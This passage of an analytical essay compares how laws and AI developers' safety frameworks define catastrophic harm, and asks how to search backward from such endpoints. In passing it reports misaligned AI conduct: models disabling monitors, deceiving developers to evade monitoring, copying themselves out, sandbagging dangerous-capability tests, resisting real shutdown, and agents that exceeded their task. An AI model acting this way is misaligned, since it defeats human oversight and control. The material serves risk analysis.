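SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

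The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. The governor signed it in December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same threshold. Illinois's governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical".

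The two limits apply separately. An attack that killed 50 people, injured nobody else and destroyed $999 million of property would exceed neither, although it would be worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody. A developer could avoid this problem by adding the harms together in its own endpoint. The two limits imply an exchange rate of about $20 million per person, which would put the first attack's total at nearly $2 billion.

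### Why a fall in share prices does not count

SB 53 defines property as tangible or intangible property, which includes shares. A fall of more than $1 billion in a company's market value could therefore have passed the threshold by itself, but a separate clause excludes losses in the value of equity from damage to or loss of property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this clause among the amendments that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. New York's law has the same clause, as did the engrossed version (the text that the first chamber passed) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

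A developer therefore can't use a firm-centred test to look for catastrophes as these laws define them. In the earlier invented example, the developer's test measured only the loss of its $100 billion in equity. SB 53 doesn't count that loss, so the funding crisis that ruined the developer would not be a catastrophe. The wave of cyberattacks that the developer survived could be one if a single attack did enough damage and the model ran it without human oversight.

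The clause applies to everyone's shares. If an AI agent attacked a stock exchange and caused a crash, pension funds could lose hundreds of billions of dollars and the incident might still fall below the threshold. One reasonable argument for excluding these losses is that including them often counts the same damage twice. A fire that destroys a $1 billion factory also lowers the value of the owner's shares by roughly $1 billion. But a crash can also destroy savings without any physical damage, and the clause excludes that loss too.

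Lost income may not count either, because the definition covers property damage and not economic losses in general. A week-long blackout could cost a region billions of dollars in wages and production but damage little equipment. Denning and Mubayi criticised the nuclear safety goals for a similar omission.

SB 53 does not specify whose property or lives count, so its endpoint is not purely external. If a model evaded control and destroyed $1.2 billion of its developer's own data, the incident would pass the threshold even if no outsider lost anything. A developer that wanted an external endpoint would have to exclude its own property, though it should presumably still count the deaths of its employees.

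### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the model. The Act's preamble mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of the American figure.

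Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. Those that sign it must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must look for other systemic risks. For each risk they set acceptance criteria, normally tiers based on what the model can do, such as how much it helps a novice who wants to make a pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin.

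A developer could probably meet these criteria without deciding how many deaths would be too many. A British bank must at least include a length of time in its impact tolerance, whereas an AI developer's number measures its model's skill, which is a much less direct measure of harm.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a minimum level of harm by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Read literally, the financial threshold is at least $200 billion, or 200 times California's $1 billion, although OpenAI's covers economic damage of all kinds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model reaches the "High" level if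 it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its other policies. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may change.

Anthropic gave nearly the same figures in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. From October 2024 the policy relied on capability thresholds instead. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

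Google DeepMind used a slightly different idea in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Its critical capability levels for misuse depend on whether the expected harm added by access to the model is severe. If a model raised the chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would add 2,000 expected deaths, even though the attack was already possible. The level descriptions don't define "severe" numerically, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same model reaches a level.

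### How Meta works backward from outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, comes closest to a reverse stress test. Meta first chooses catastrophic outcomes that it must strive to prevent. It then works backward to threat scenarios (descriptions of how a model could contribute to the outcome) and the capabilities a model would need for them. Finally, it tests whether a particular model has those capabilities. Meta says it works in this order because the outcomes people want to prevent change more slowly than AI capabilities do.

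The chains for three of its outcomes look like this, in simplified form:

| | Cyberattack | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Attacks that cause mass casualties or major financial loss become much easier or cheaper | Small groups with little skill can obtain known chemical or biological weapons | People can no longer monitor what an AI system is doing |
| **Threat scenario** | A model helps to break into an organisation with typical security and hold it to ransom | Such a group learns to carry out complex laboratory procedures | The model disables its monitors |
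| **Capability needed** | Planning and running an intrusion without setting off alarms | Graduate-level biology and chemistry, explained for non-experts | Recognising the monitors and interfering with them |
| **Test** | Breaking into a realistic company network | Comparison with human experts | Doing a hidden task alongside the requested one |

An outcome must meet four criteria to be included in Meta's framework. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can identify a causal path to it and simulate at least part of that path. It must be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost, or with the same level of skill, without general-purpose AI. And its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses other processes to deal with harms that build up gradually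 or can be partly repaired. OpenAI published almost the same list of criteria two months after Meta's first version.

The first criterion, which requires a known path to an outcome before it can be included, would be a mistake in a reverse stress test, because the purpose of the test is to discover unknown paths. A developer that applied it would never search for paths to the outcomes it understands least. Meta has a practical reason for the rule, since it cannot test a model for a danger that nobody can describe. It also keeps a separate list of outcomes that need more research, including nuclear weapons and harm from drones or other machines under AI control. But this puts the search Meta has least experience with outside its main process.

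After choosing the outcomes and scenarios, Meta tests the model without its safeguards. For cyberattacks it begins with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower. The threshold is stricter than it sounds. If a model solves a puzzle with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is

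$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

This reaches 75% when $p$ is only about 13%. Meta gives a model that reaches the threshold harder tests and treats it as high-risk in the meantime. Meta confirms that rating if, for example, the model can break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering an alarm.

Meta then adds safeguards, and it may deploy a high-risk model only after validating that they have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. At the critical level, Meta also restricts further development, but it promises the tightest protection of such a model only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The outcomes in its framework fall mostly outside the company, but the company's own costs can limit part of its response.

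The weakest connection is between the outcome and the safeguard. Meta's example of an acceptable result for biological risks is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when the questioner uses typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta does not calculate how likely a biological attack would be at those rates. The American nuclear regulator could start with the risk of death it was willing to accept and work out how rare core damage had to be. Nobody has made a similar calculation for the 40% rate, and it isn't obvious how to make one.

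Some of Meta's outcomes are already surrogates for the final harm. Its two loss-of-control outcomes are that people can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or can no longer monitor the model while it operates. Meta found that many paths to disaster pass through the failure of the same few controls, so it uses those failures as outcomes instead of trying to list the disasters that might follow. It assumes that catastrophe would eventually result. Using surrogates this way, as nuclear plants do with core damage, seems sensible when the final harm is so hard to foresee, but the path from a failed monitor to a catastrophe is still mostly conjecture.

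### "Uniquely enable" and "substantially contribute"

Meta has to judge how much its model would contribute to each threat scenario. Under the first version of its framework (Meta, 2025), a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. The 2026 version mainly applies a broader test of whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning that it would be a material factor in the outcome.

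Suppose a terrorist group attempts an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Its chance of success is 1% without AI and 10% with Meta's model. The model does not uniquely enable the attack, since the group might have succeeded anyway. But it makes success ten times as likely and adds 900 expected deaths, so it very probably counts as a substantial contribution. The 2025 version would have put this model at a lower level, "high", for models that gave significant uplift, and Meta would have withheld it until safeguards reduced the risk. That version would not have required Meta to stop developing the model, because the model did not uniquely enable the attack.

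Now suppose a competitor has already released a model that gives the group the same 10% chance. Neither model is unique, so neither meets the 2025 test for the critical level, even though the attack is ten times as likely as it would be without them. This omission is the more serious one because leading developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of one another.

One possible defense of the narrow test is that withholding Meta's model saves nobody if the competitor's is already available. That is true of Meta's decision taken alone, but the competitor can use the same argument. The defense also assumes that the competitor's model will stay available and that its safeguards will never improve.

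The 2026 version partly solves this problem. Its "net new" criterion compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI, while the 2025 version compared it with all existing tools. SB 53 similarly exempts information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models. In the example, such a study would compare a group using Meta's model with a group using the competitor's, and would show no uplift.

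The choice of comparison also matters because small increases can add up across successive models. If each of nine models raised the group's chance of success by one percentage point, the chance would rise from 1% to 10%. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it might never find a substantial contribution. It would see the whole increase if it compared each model with a world without AI.

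Even with the right comparison, the broader test leaves out contributions that are too small to be material but occur very often. It also depends heavily on judgement, since Meta gives no minimum for a material factor. SB 53 uses the words "materially contribute" but does not define them either. New York's law also lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. That argument could help the developer in court, but a search for dangerous scenarios should not exclude a scenario because someone else would be responsible. When a terrorist is responsible for an attack, the developer should still want to know that its model helped.

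But Meta loosened the consequences for both levels. The instruction at the critical level used to be to stop development, and now it allows development with safeguards. The high level changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The difference is smaller than these labels suggest, because the 2025 version also let Meta continue once it had found adequate safeguards.

### The definitions compared

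Most of these definitions would need some work before a developer could search backward from them. The dates in the table refer to the versions described above.

| | Unit of harm | Threshold | One incident or total | Causal link | Main exclusions | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, New York, Illinois** | Deaths, serious injuries, property damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion | One incident | Model materially contributes in one of three ways | Loss of equity value, public information, lawful federal activity | Anyone, including the developer |
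| **EU AI Act** | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Significant impact; no number | Not specified | Risk is specific to the most capable models | Harm that cannot spread at scale | Mainly people and markets in the EU |
| **OpenAI (2025)** | Deaths, grave injuries, economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Model amplifies or creates a route to harm | Harm that is gradual and can be remedied | Anyone |
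| **Anthropic (2023)** | Deaths, damage | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Not specified | Model directly causes harm that would not otherwise happen | Indirect harm | Anyone |
| **Google DeepMind (2025)** | Expected harm | "Severe"; no number | Not specified | Access to the model adds to expected harm | Dangers outside the listed capabilities | Anyone |
| **Meta (2026)** | Casualties, financial loss, spread of weapons, loss of control | "Large-scale" or "significant"; no number | Can be a total, as with mass fraud | Model is a material factor | Harm that is gradual or partly remediable | Anyone |

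### Three test cases

Applying the definitions to the same three cases makes their differences easier to see. The first is a single incident that kills 60 people. The second is many small harms that add up to $5 billion. In the third, a group takes permanent political control of a country without killing anyone.

| | 60 deaths | $5 billion in small harms | Permanent loss of political control |
|---|---|---|---|
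| **California, New York, Illinois** | Yes, if the model acted in one of the three listed ways | Probably not | No |
| **EU AI Act** | Unclear | Possibly | Probably |
| **OpenAI (2025)** | No | No | No |
| **Anthropic (2023)** | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| **Google DeepMind (2025)** | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly, if manipulation led to it |
| **Meta (2026)** | Unclear | Yes, if the harm is fraud | Only if people lost control of the AI itself |

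Under the state laws, whether an incident that kills 60 people counts as catastrophic depends on how they died. If an unsupervised AI agent attacked a hospital's computers and 60 patients died, the incident would count. If a hospital's AI system recommended the wrong dose and doctors approved it, the deaths would not count, because the model had human oversight and committed no crime. Even if the system controlled the drug pumps without human oversight, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, since a mistake is not murder or assault. California's definition therefore covers attacks and escapes but leaves out many ordinary accidents, however many people they kill.

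Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can be a serious incident that the developer has to report. A risk of 60 deaths may also be systemic, depending on whether the harm can spread. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths, so 60 would fall far below it.

Suppose criminals use a model to run automated scams and take $10,000 each from 500,000 people, for a total of $5 billion. The state laws require a single incident, so these thefts probably don't qualify as a catastrophe unless a court treats the whole campaign as one incident. New York's original bill didn't have this requirement and might have covered them. The requirement can exclude much larger incidents too. A model could cause six unrelated disasters at $900 million each, or $5.4 billion altogether, and none of them would legally be a catastrophe.

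Meta handles this case best, because one of its listed outcomes is major financial loss from large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. But none of its outcomes would cover the $5 billion if it came from millions of small errors in financial advice.

In a permanent loss of political control, the officials who run a country use AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing, and cancel elections for good. They could do this without killing anyone or damaging property, so the harm would be zero in the units that the state laws and OpenAI use. If American federal officials changed the law first, their actions might also count as lawful federal activity, which the state laws exclude.

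Meta's loss-of-control outcomes do not fit either, because the AI in this case does what its operators want and it is the citizens who lose control. The EU's definition fits best because it includes harm to society as a whole, and the preamble names democratic processes. But the definition has no unit or threshold, so a developer would still have to decide when a country had lost control of its government.

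### From a legal threshold to an endpoint

A legal threshold and an endpoint have different purposes. The threshold in SB 53 determines which risks a large developer must describe in its published framework and which incidents it must report. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If it fails to report, or breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation, so a developer whose model contributed to 1,000 deaths would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and reported the incident on time. Victims could still sue under other laws.

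A fairly low and simple threshold makes sense for such a duty, because everyone must be able to tell whether it applies. A list of causes is also useful, because it means developers don't have to report every accident that involves their software. In a reverse stress test, however, the same list would supply some of the causes the test is meant to find. A developer that started from SB 53's full definition would look for weapons, unsupervised crimes and escapes because the definition names them, and would miss the hospital that gave 60 patients the wrong dose. The word "foreseeable" creates a similar problem, because the test is supposed to find events that nobody foresaw.

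The threshold is also too low to find the worst cases. Suppose the probability of an AI incident with at least $n$ deaths is proportional to $1/n$. Among incidents with at least 50 deaths, only one in 20 would kill at least 1,000 people, and one in 20,000 would kill at least a million. A search for the most plausible way to pass the threshold would find an incident with slightly more than 50 deaths. The developer might prevent that incident with measures that would do nothing to prevent a pandemic.

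Some events that developers must report under these laws could serve as surrogate endpoints. One is a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such deception even if nobody is hurt. A developer could assume that it had already happened and work backward to how its staff failed to notice.

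To turn SB 53's definition into an endpoint, a developer could keep deaths, injuries and damage as the units but drop the word "foreseeable", the three listed causes and the requirement of a single incident. It could then run separate searches starting from 50, 1,000 and a million deaths. It would need another endpoint for the loss of political control, because a search that starts from deaths or financial damage would not find it, however high the threshold.

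## Outcomes that are irreversible, gradual or caused by several developers

A count of deaths or dollars measures only the size of a harm, not whether it can be reversed. A search that starts from a million deaths will find worse events than one that starts from 50, but not necessarily irreversible ones. A count also works best when the harm happens on a particular day and one developer's model clearly caused it. Some of the outcomes people fear from AI could take decades, or result from the combined effect of many companies' models.

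### Severity and irreversibility

An outcome is irreversible if nobody can later restore what people lost. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so an endpoint has to specify who loses what. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. A global recession is "endurable", while a genocide can be "terminal" for the group it targets. A risk is existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning it could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom describes Chernobyl and Bhopal as "mere ripples" by this standard because they were tragic for the people affected but did not change the long-term fate of the species.

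An outcome can be very severe without being irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020) that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, yet civilisation did not collapse. An outcome can also be irreversible without killing anyone, as in the earlier case of officials who use AI to cancel elections for good. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts a worldwide version of this, an "unrecoverable dystopia", as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

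Counting only irreversible outcomes as failures can greatly lower a risk estimate. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk of a collapse of civilisation at 1 in 2, while Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 6. Ord explains in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* that Rees included collapses from which people might recover, so both figures could be correct.

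Showing that a loss is permanent is hard, because a country that has not recovered after 50 years might still recover after 60. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore want anyone who calls an outcome irreversible to explain why no realistic way back remains. Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a catastrophe by its eventual result or by the prospects at the time, a dispute that Greaves (2023) covers in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Suppose a war leaves humanity with a 5% chance of ever rebuilding, and humanity does rebuild. The war was probably an existential catastrophe if judged by the prospects just after it, but not if judged by the eventual result. A stress test needs to judge outcomes by their prospects, because a board has to act before anyone knows how things will turn out.

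Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent outcome into two parts:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

$E$ is a permanent outcome, which can be extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. $C$ is a civilisation-wide catastrophe involving AI, and $Q$ is the chance that people avoid every permanent outcome after such a catastrophe. They give no estimates, but suppose the catastrophe has a 1% probability and people would avoid a permanent outcome in 95% of cases. The chance of a permanent outcome following a catastrophe is then 0.05%. If people also have a 0.1% chance of permanently losing their influence without a catastrophe, that possibility makes up two-thirds of the total chance of a permanent outcome, and a search that starts from mass deaths would miss it.

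### Why the response has to come earlier

Many of the responses in a bank's reverse stress test, such as cutting the dividend or raising capital, come after the damage has begun, and the bank can learn from the experience. Bostrom argues that this approach is unworkable for existential risks because there is no opportunity to learn from errors. Nobody would be left to carry out a recovery plan after extinction, and any attempt to recover from a permanent dictatorship would by definition fail. When a developer works backward from such an outcome, every useful response must therefore come before it.

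A response is useful only if people complete it in time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{left}}$$

Here $t_{\text{left}}$ is the time between the first warning sign and the point of no return. Suppose hackers need six hours to copy a developer's model. The developer takes two hours to notice, its executives take three hours to approve a response, and its engineers take two hours to disconnect the servers. This adds up to seven hours, so the hackers finish copying the model. If the engineers could disconnect the servers without approval, they would finish after four hours. A bank that misses a deadline by an hour can often still limit its losses, but the developer cannot get the copy back.

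It is still worth planning for what happens if prevention fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticises developers for concentrating on tests and release decisions while neglecting how they, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Even very reliable prevention fails eventually. If a developer has a 99% chance of stopping each of 200 independent attempts to misuse its model, it has only a 13% chance of stopping them all. Most failures will presumably be recoverable at first, and a good response can keep them that way. A developer's test can therefore include recovery actions, as a bank's does, but it has to tie them to events early enough that recovery is still possible.

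### The missing upper bound

Engineers in most industries know roughly how bad the worst accident could be. A bridge collapse can kill everyone on the bridge, but not a billion people. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers of frontier AI have no such bound to rely on. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its dangerous abilities, a problem that bridge inspectors don't face. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of yet, and to stop when the risk exceeds the benefits.

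How much the bound matters depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get deadlier. If the probability of at least $n$ deaths is proportional to $1/n$, as assumed in the previous section, each tenfold range contributes the same number of expected deaths, because its incidents are ten times as deadly as those in the range below but a tenth as likely. If the worst possible incident killed 50,000 people, incidents with 50 to 5,000 deaths would account for 58% of the expected deaths. If the worst incident killed all eight billion people, they would account for 23%. A developer that stopped its search at 5,000 deaths would leave out most of the expected harm in the second case.

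One reply is that other technologies have no natural bound on their worst case either, if we count everything people do with them. Bostrom observes that nuclear reactors cannot destroy the planet, but that keeping the same technology out of weapons may be very hard in practice. He also describes Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every animal it infected. The nuclear industry's worst case looks bounded partly because analysts consider power plants separately from bombs.

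One reply, listed in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, is that physical and infrastructural constraints would prevent a fast takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in many places and under very different conditions, so anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. These are good reasons to think the very worst outcomes are less likely than the $1/n$ assumption implies. But a developer can't derive a maximum number of deaths for its test from them, and a slow takeover would give an AI more time to overcome physical constraints.

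### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and governments serve people's interests tolerably well mainly because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less need to listen to them.

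Each step towards this outcome can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster competitor, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Trying to fix one part of the problem can also make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

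The economy might grow quickly throughout. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the more extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance, through which people have often redirected new technologies. He makes the same criticism of Kasirzadeh's account, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

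The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives and gives no evidence that resistance would fail. Workers and voters would still have most of their power in the early stages and could use it. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems possible but far from inevitable. It is still a candidate for an endpoint, because a reverse stress test does not require the assumed outcome to be likely.

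### Searching backward without a date

The larger difficulty for a reverse stress test is that gradual disempowerment does not happen at a particular time. Suppose people make 90% of the important decisions in a country, and their share falls by three percentage points a year. If a developer sets its endpoint at 50%, the share falls below it in year 14. In that year, as in year 5, a few more offices bought a better AI product. No event in year 14 explains the loss of control, and with an endpoint of 60% the developer would have examined a different year and had the same problem.

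Searching further back for a cause doesn't help much. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from generally capable AI to the loss of human jobs, and then to people who cannot afford basic needs. Because the path starts with a useful model that most people want, risk managers can do little at that stage and have to concentrate on how society adopts AI and supports people. A developer that followed the path back would arrive at its own successful product, and the obvious preventive measure would be not to sell it. Few boards would agree to that to prevent a harm decades away.

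The point of no return could also come long before anyone feels harmed. Once a government's police and army rely mainly on AI, mass protests may no longer be able to force the government to change course. Citizens might discover this only ten years later, when they have a reason to protest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex laws have become. They leave the question of where the tipping points lie for future research.

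A developer could get around part of this problem by assuming a specific event that reveals the loss. Suppose that in 2040 a newly elected government orders the tax authority to stop using AI, and the officials reply that they can't. The developer then has a definite starting point for its search and can ask why no employees still know how to do the work, why no alternative system exists and whether its own contracts made switching difficult. The event would show dangerous dependence but would not prove that the loss is permanent, because the government might manage the change in another five years.

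### When no single developer is responsible

Suppose that if a country's public services had to stop using AI at short notice, human staff could take over at most half of the services' work. If AI does more than half, the government can no longer switch it off safely, even after discovering a serious fault. Five developers each supply AI that does 15% of the work.

| | One developer | All five together |
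|---|---|---|
| **Share of the work** | 15% | 75% |
| **Enough to exceed the 50% limit?** | No | Yes |
| **Share left if they withdraw** | 60% | 0% |
| **Would withdrawal bring the share within the limit?** | No | Yes |

Each developer could run a careful test and find nothing wrong. Its systems could not cause the problem by themselves, because their 15% share is far below the limit. The problem would also exist without them, because the other four developers' systems would still do 60% of the work. Both findings seem to excuse the developer. At least two developers would have to withdraw to bring the share below 50%.

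Testing the models may not reveal the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues note that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its specification. The developers are in the same position as the ten banks that each survived a €3 billion loss but together left the economy short of credit. A test modelled on Acharya and colleagues' measure for banks would start from the assumption that AI had already passed the 50% limit and estimate each developer's contribution, which would require figures from all five.

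Developers' separate risks can also add up to more than any of them would accept. Suppose a developer considers a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe tolerable and estimates its own chance at 0.5%, so it passes its test. If ten developers are in the same position and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 4.9% in a year and 39% over ten years.

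A developer that withdraws alone bears the loss and may achieve nothing. Ord sees the same problem between countries, because if one holds off on a technology, others may go ahead and create a similar risk. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which a group can avoid disaster only if its members contribute enough in total. When the players did not know the threshold, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. In the public services example, developers who knew that the limit was 50% could negotiate a maximum share for each. If they knew only that it was between 40% and 90%, each could hope that there was still room to grow. Publishing a rough figure would give them a number to agree on, though it would not remove the uncertainty.

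### The last point from which people could recover

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by starting from an earlier event, ideally the last point from which people could still recover. This event would be a surrogate endpoint, like core damage in a nuclear reactor. Starting there also lets the developer plan what to do next, as a bank does in the final step of its test. Such planning is possible if the test assumes that a model has been stolen, but not if it assumes human extinction.

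The last recoverable point depends on who has to act. If a terrorist uses a model to help create a pathogen, the developer's last chance to act may be when the model answers their questions. The police might have several more months, and health authorities might have until the first infected people board a plane. The developer should probably use the earliest of these points, since it controls the model but not what the police or health authorities do. It should also leave a margin, because nobody knows exactly when recovery becomes impossible.

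Here is how three candidates compare:

| | How observable | How strongly linked to the final harm | Catastrophes that bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft of model weights** | Sometimes, since copying leaves the original in place | Depends on the thief and on which models are freely available | Misuse through ordinary accounts; gradual disempowerment |
| **Model operating outside its developer's control** | Fairly easy inside the developer's systems, hard elsewhere | Strong for a very capable model, weak for others | Misuse by people; gradual disempowerment |
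| **Loss of the ability to shut a system down** | Partly, through regular drills | Strong, especially when essential services depend on the system | Harm that continues after shutdown; misuse by whoever controls the switch |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards. The theft is irreversible for the developer, which cannot recall the copy, although governments may still have time to prepare for what the thief might do. The consequences vary a lot with the thief. A rival company might only want to save on research, and a small criminal group might lack the computers to run the model. Some developers publish their weights, so a theft matters most when the stolen model is much more capable than the public ones.

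The danger from a model that escapes its developer's control depends on what it can do next. Mengesha describes an ambiguous situation in which a model copies itself out of the developer's systems but can't improve itself. Current company policies have no explicit triggers or response plans for this situation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond their task, but no catastrophe followed.

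A worse flaw in this endpoint is that the most dangerous models may be the hardest to observe. Collman and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes found models trying to conceal worrying behaviour. They think developers may have only a narrow window to detect a dangerous ability before a model learns to hide it. A count of known escapes could therefore fall while the danger increased.

The ability to shut a system down seems the best of these candidates. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, shutdown works if people recognise the danger in time, can reach all the parts involved and do not create a greater hazard by switching them off. A developer and its customers could check some of this by turning a system off for a day and seeing whether hospitals and public offices keep working. Such a drill would have exposed the problem in the public services example long before the share reached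 75%, provided it included all five developers. It would reveal less about a model that behaves well in drills and resists only when the shutdown is real.

Shutdown also can't undo harm that a system has already set in motion. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, turning it off will not contain the outbreak. Even a perfect shutdown procedure would therefore not prevent every catastrophe, and any other surrogate would also miss some. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model's weights, and one theft in 20 leads to a catastrophe, for an annual risk of 0.1%. If catastrophes that involve no theft have a probability of 0.2% a year, halving the number of thefts would only reduce the total from 0.3% to 0.25%. The developer might report that it had halved its risk, although the risk to people outside the firm would have fallen by only one-sixth.

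A terrorist could get help from the model through an ordinary paid account without any of the three events occurring, since nobody steals the model, it never escapes and the developer can turn it off at any time. For this case, the developer could start by assuming that a group has received the help it needs but has not yet attacked. This is hard to observe, because many of the group's questions might look like a biology student's. But the developer may still have records of the conversations, and the attack may be months away.

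Officials who use AI to end elections could bypass all three as well, because they would control the models lawfully and have no wish to shut them down. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. An endpoint could be the moment when a government no longer needs these people. Outsiders could track part of this change through military and police purchases, though governments would probably keep much of it secret.

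## Searching backward from harm to society

A developer that has chosen an external endpoint also needs a way to search backward from it. In principle, this takes one small change to the formula banks use to find their most probable failure. The threshold $K$ applies to $H(s)$, the harm that scenario $s$ does to people outside the firm, instead of the firm's own loss $L(s)$. The formula then returns the most probable scenario in which that harm is at least $K$.

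Whoever runs the search must be able to calculate the harm in each scenario and judge which scenarios are more probable. Banks have decades of loan-loss data to help them do this. A study of the copper trade suggests that such a search is also possible for some harms to society.

### Tracing a shortage of copper wire

In *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025), Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues started from falls of 5%, 20% and 50% in American imports of copper wire and looked for the disruptions most likely to cause them. They describe their work as the first reverse stress test of a complex supply chain. The endpoint is external because it measures what reaches a whole country, regardless of any one company's losses. It is also a surrogate, since a fall in imports harms people only if American factories and stockpiles can't fill the gap.

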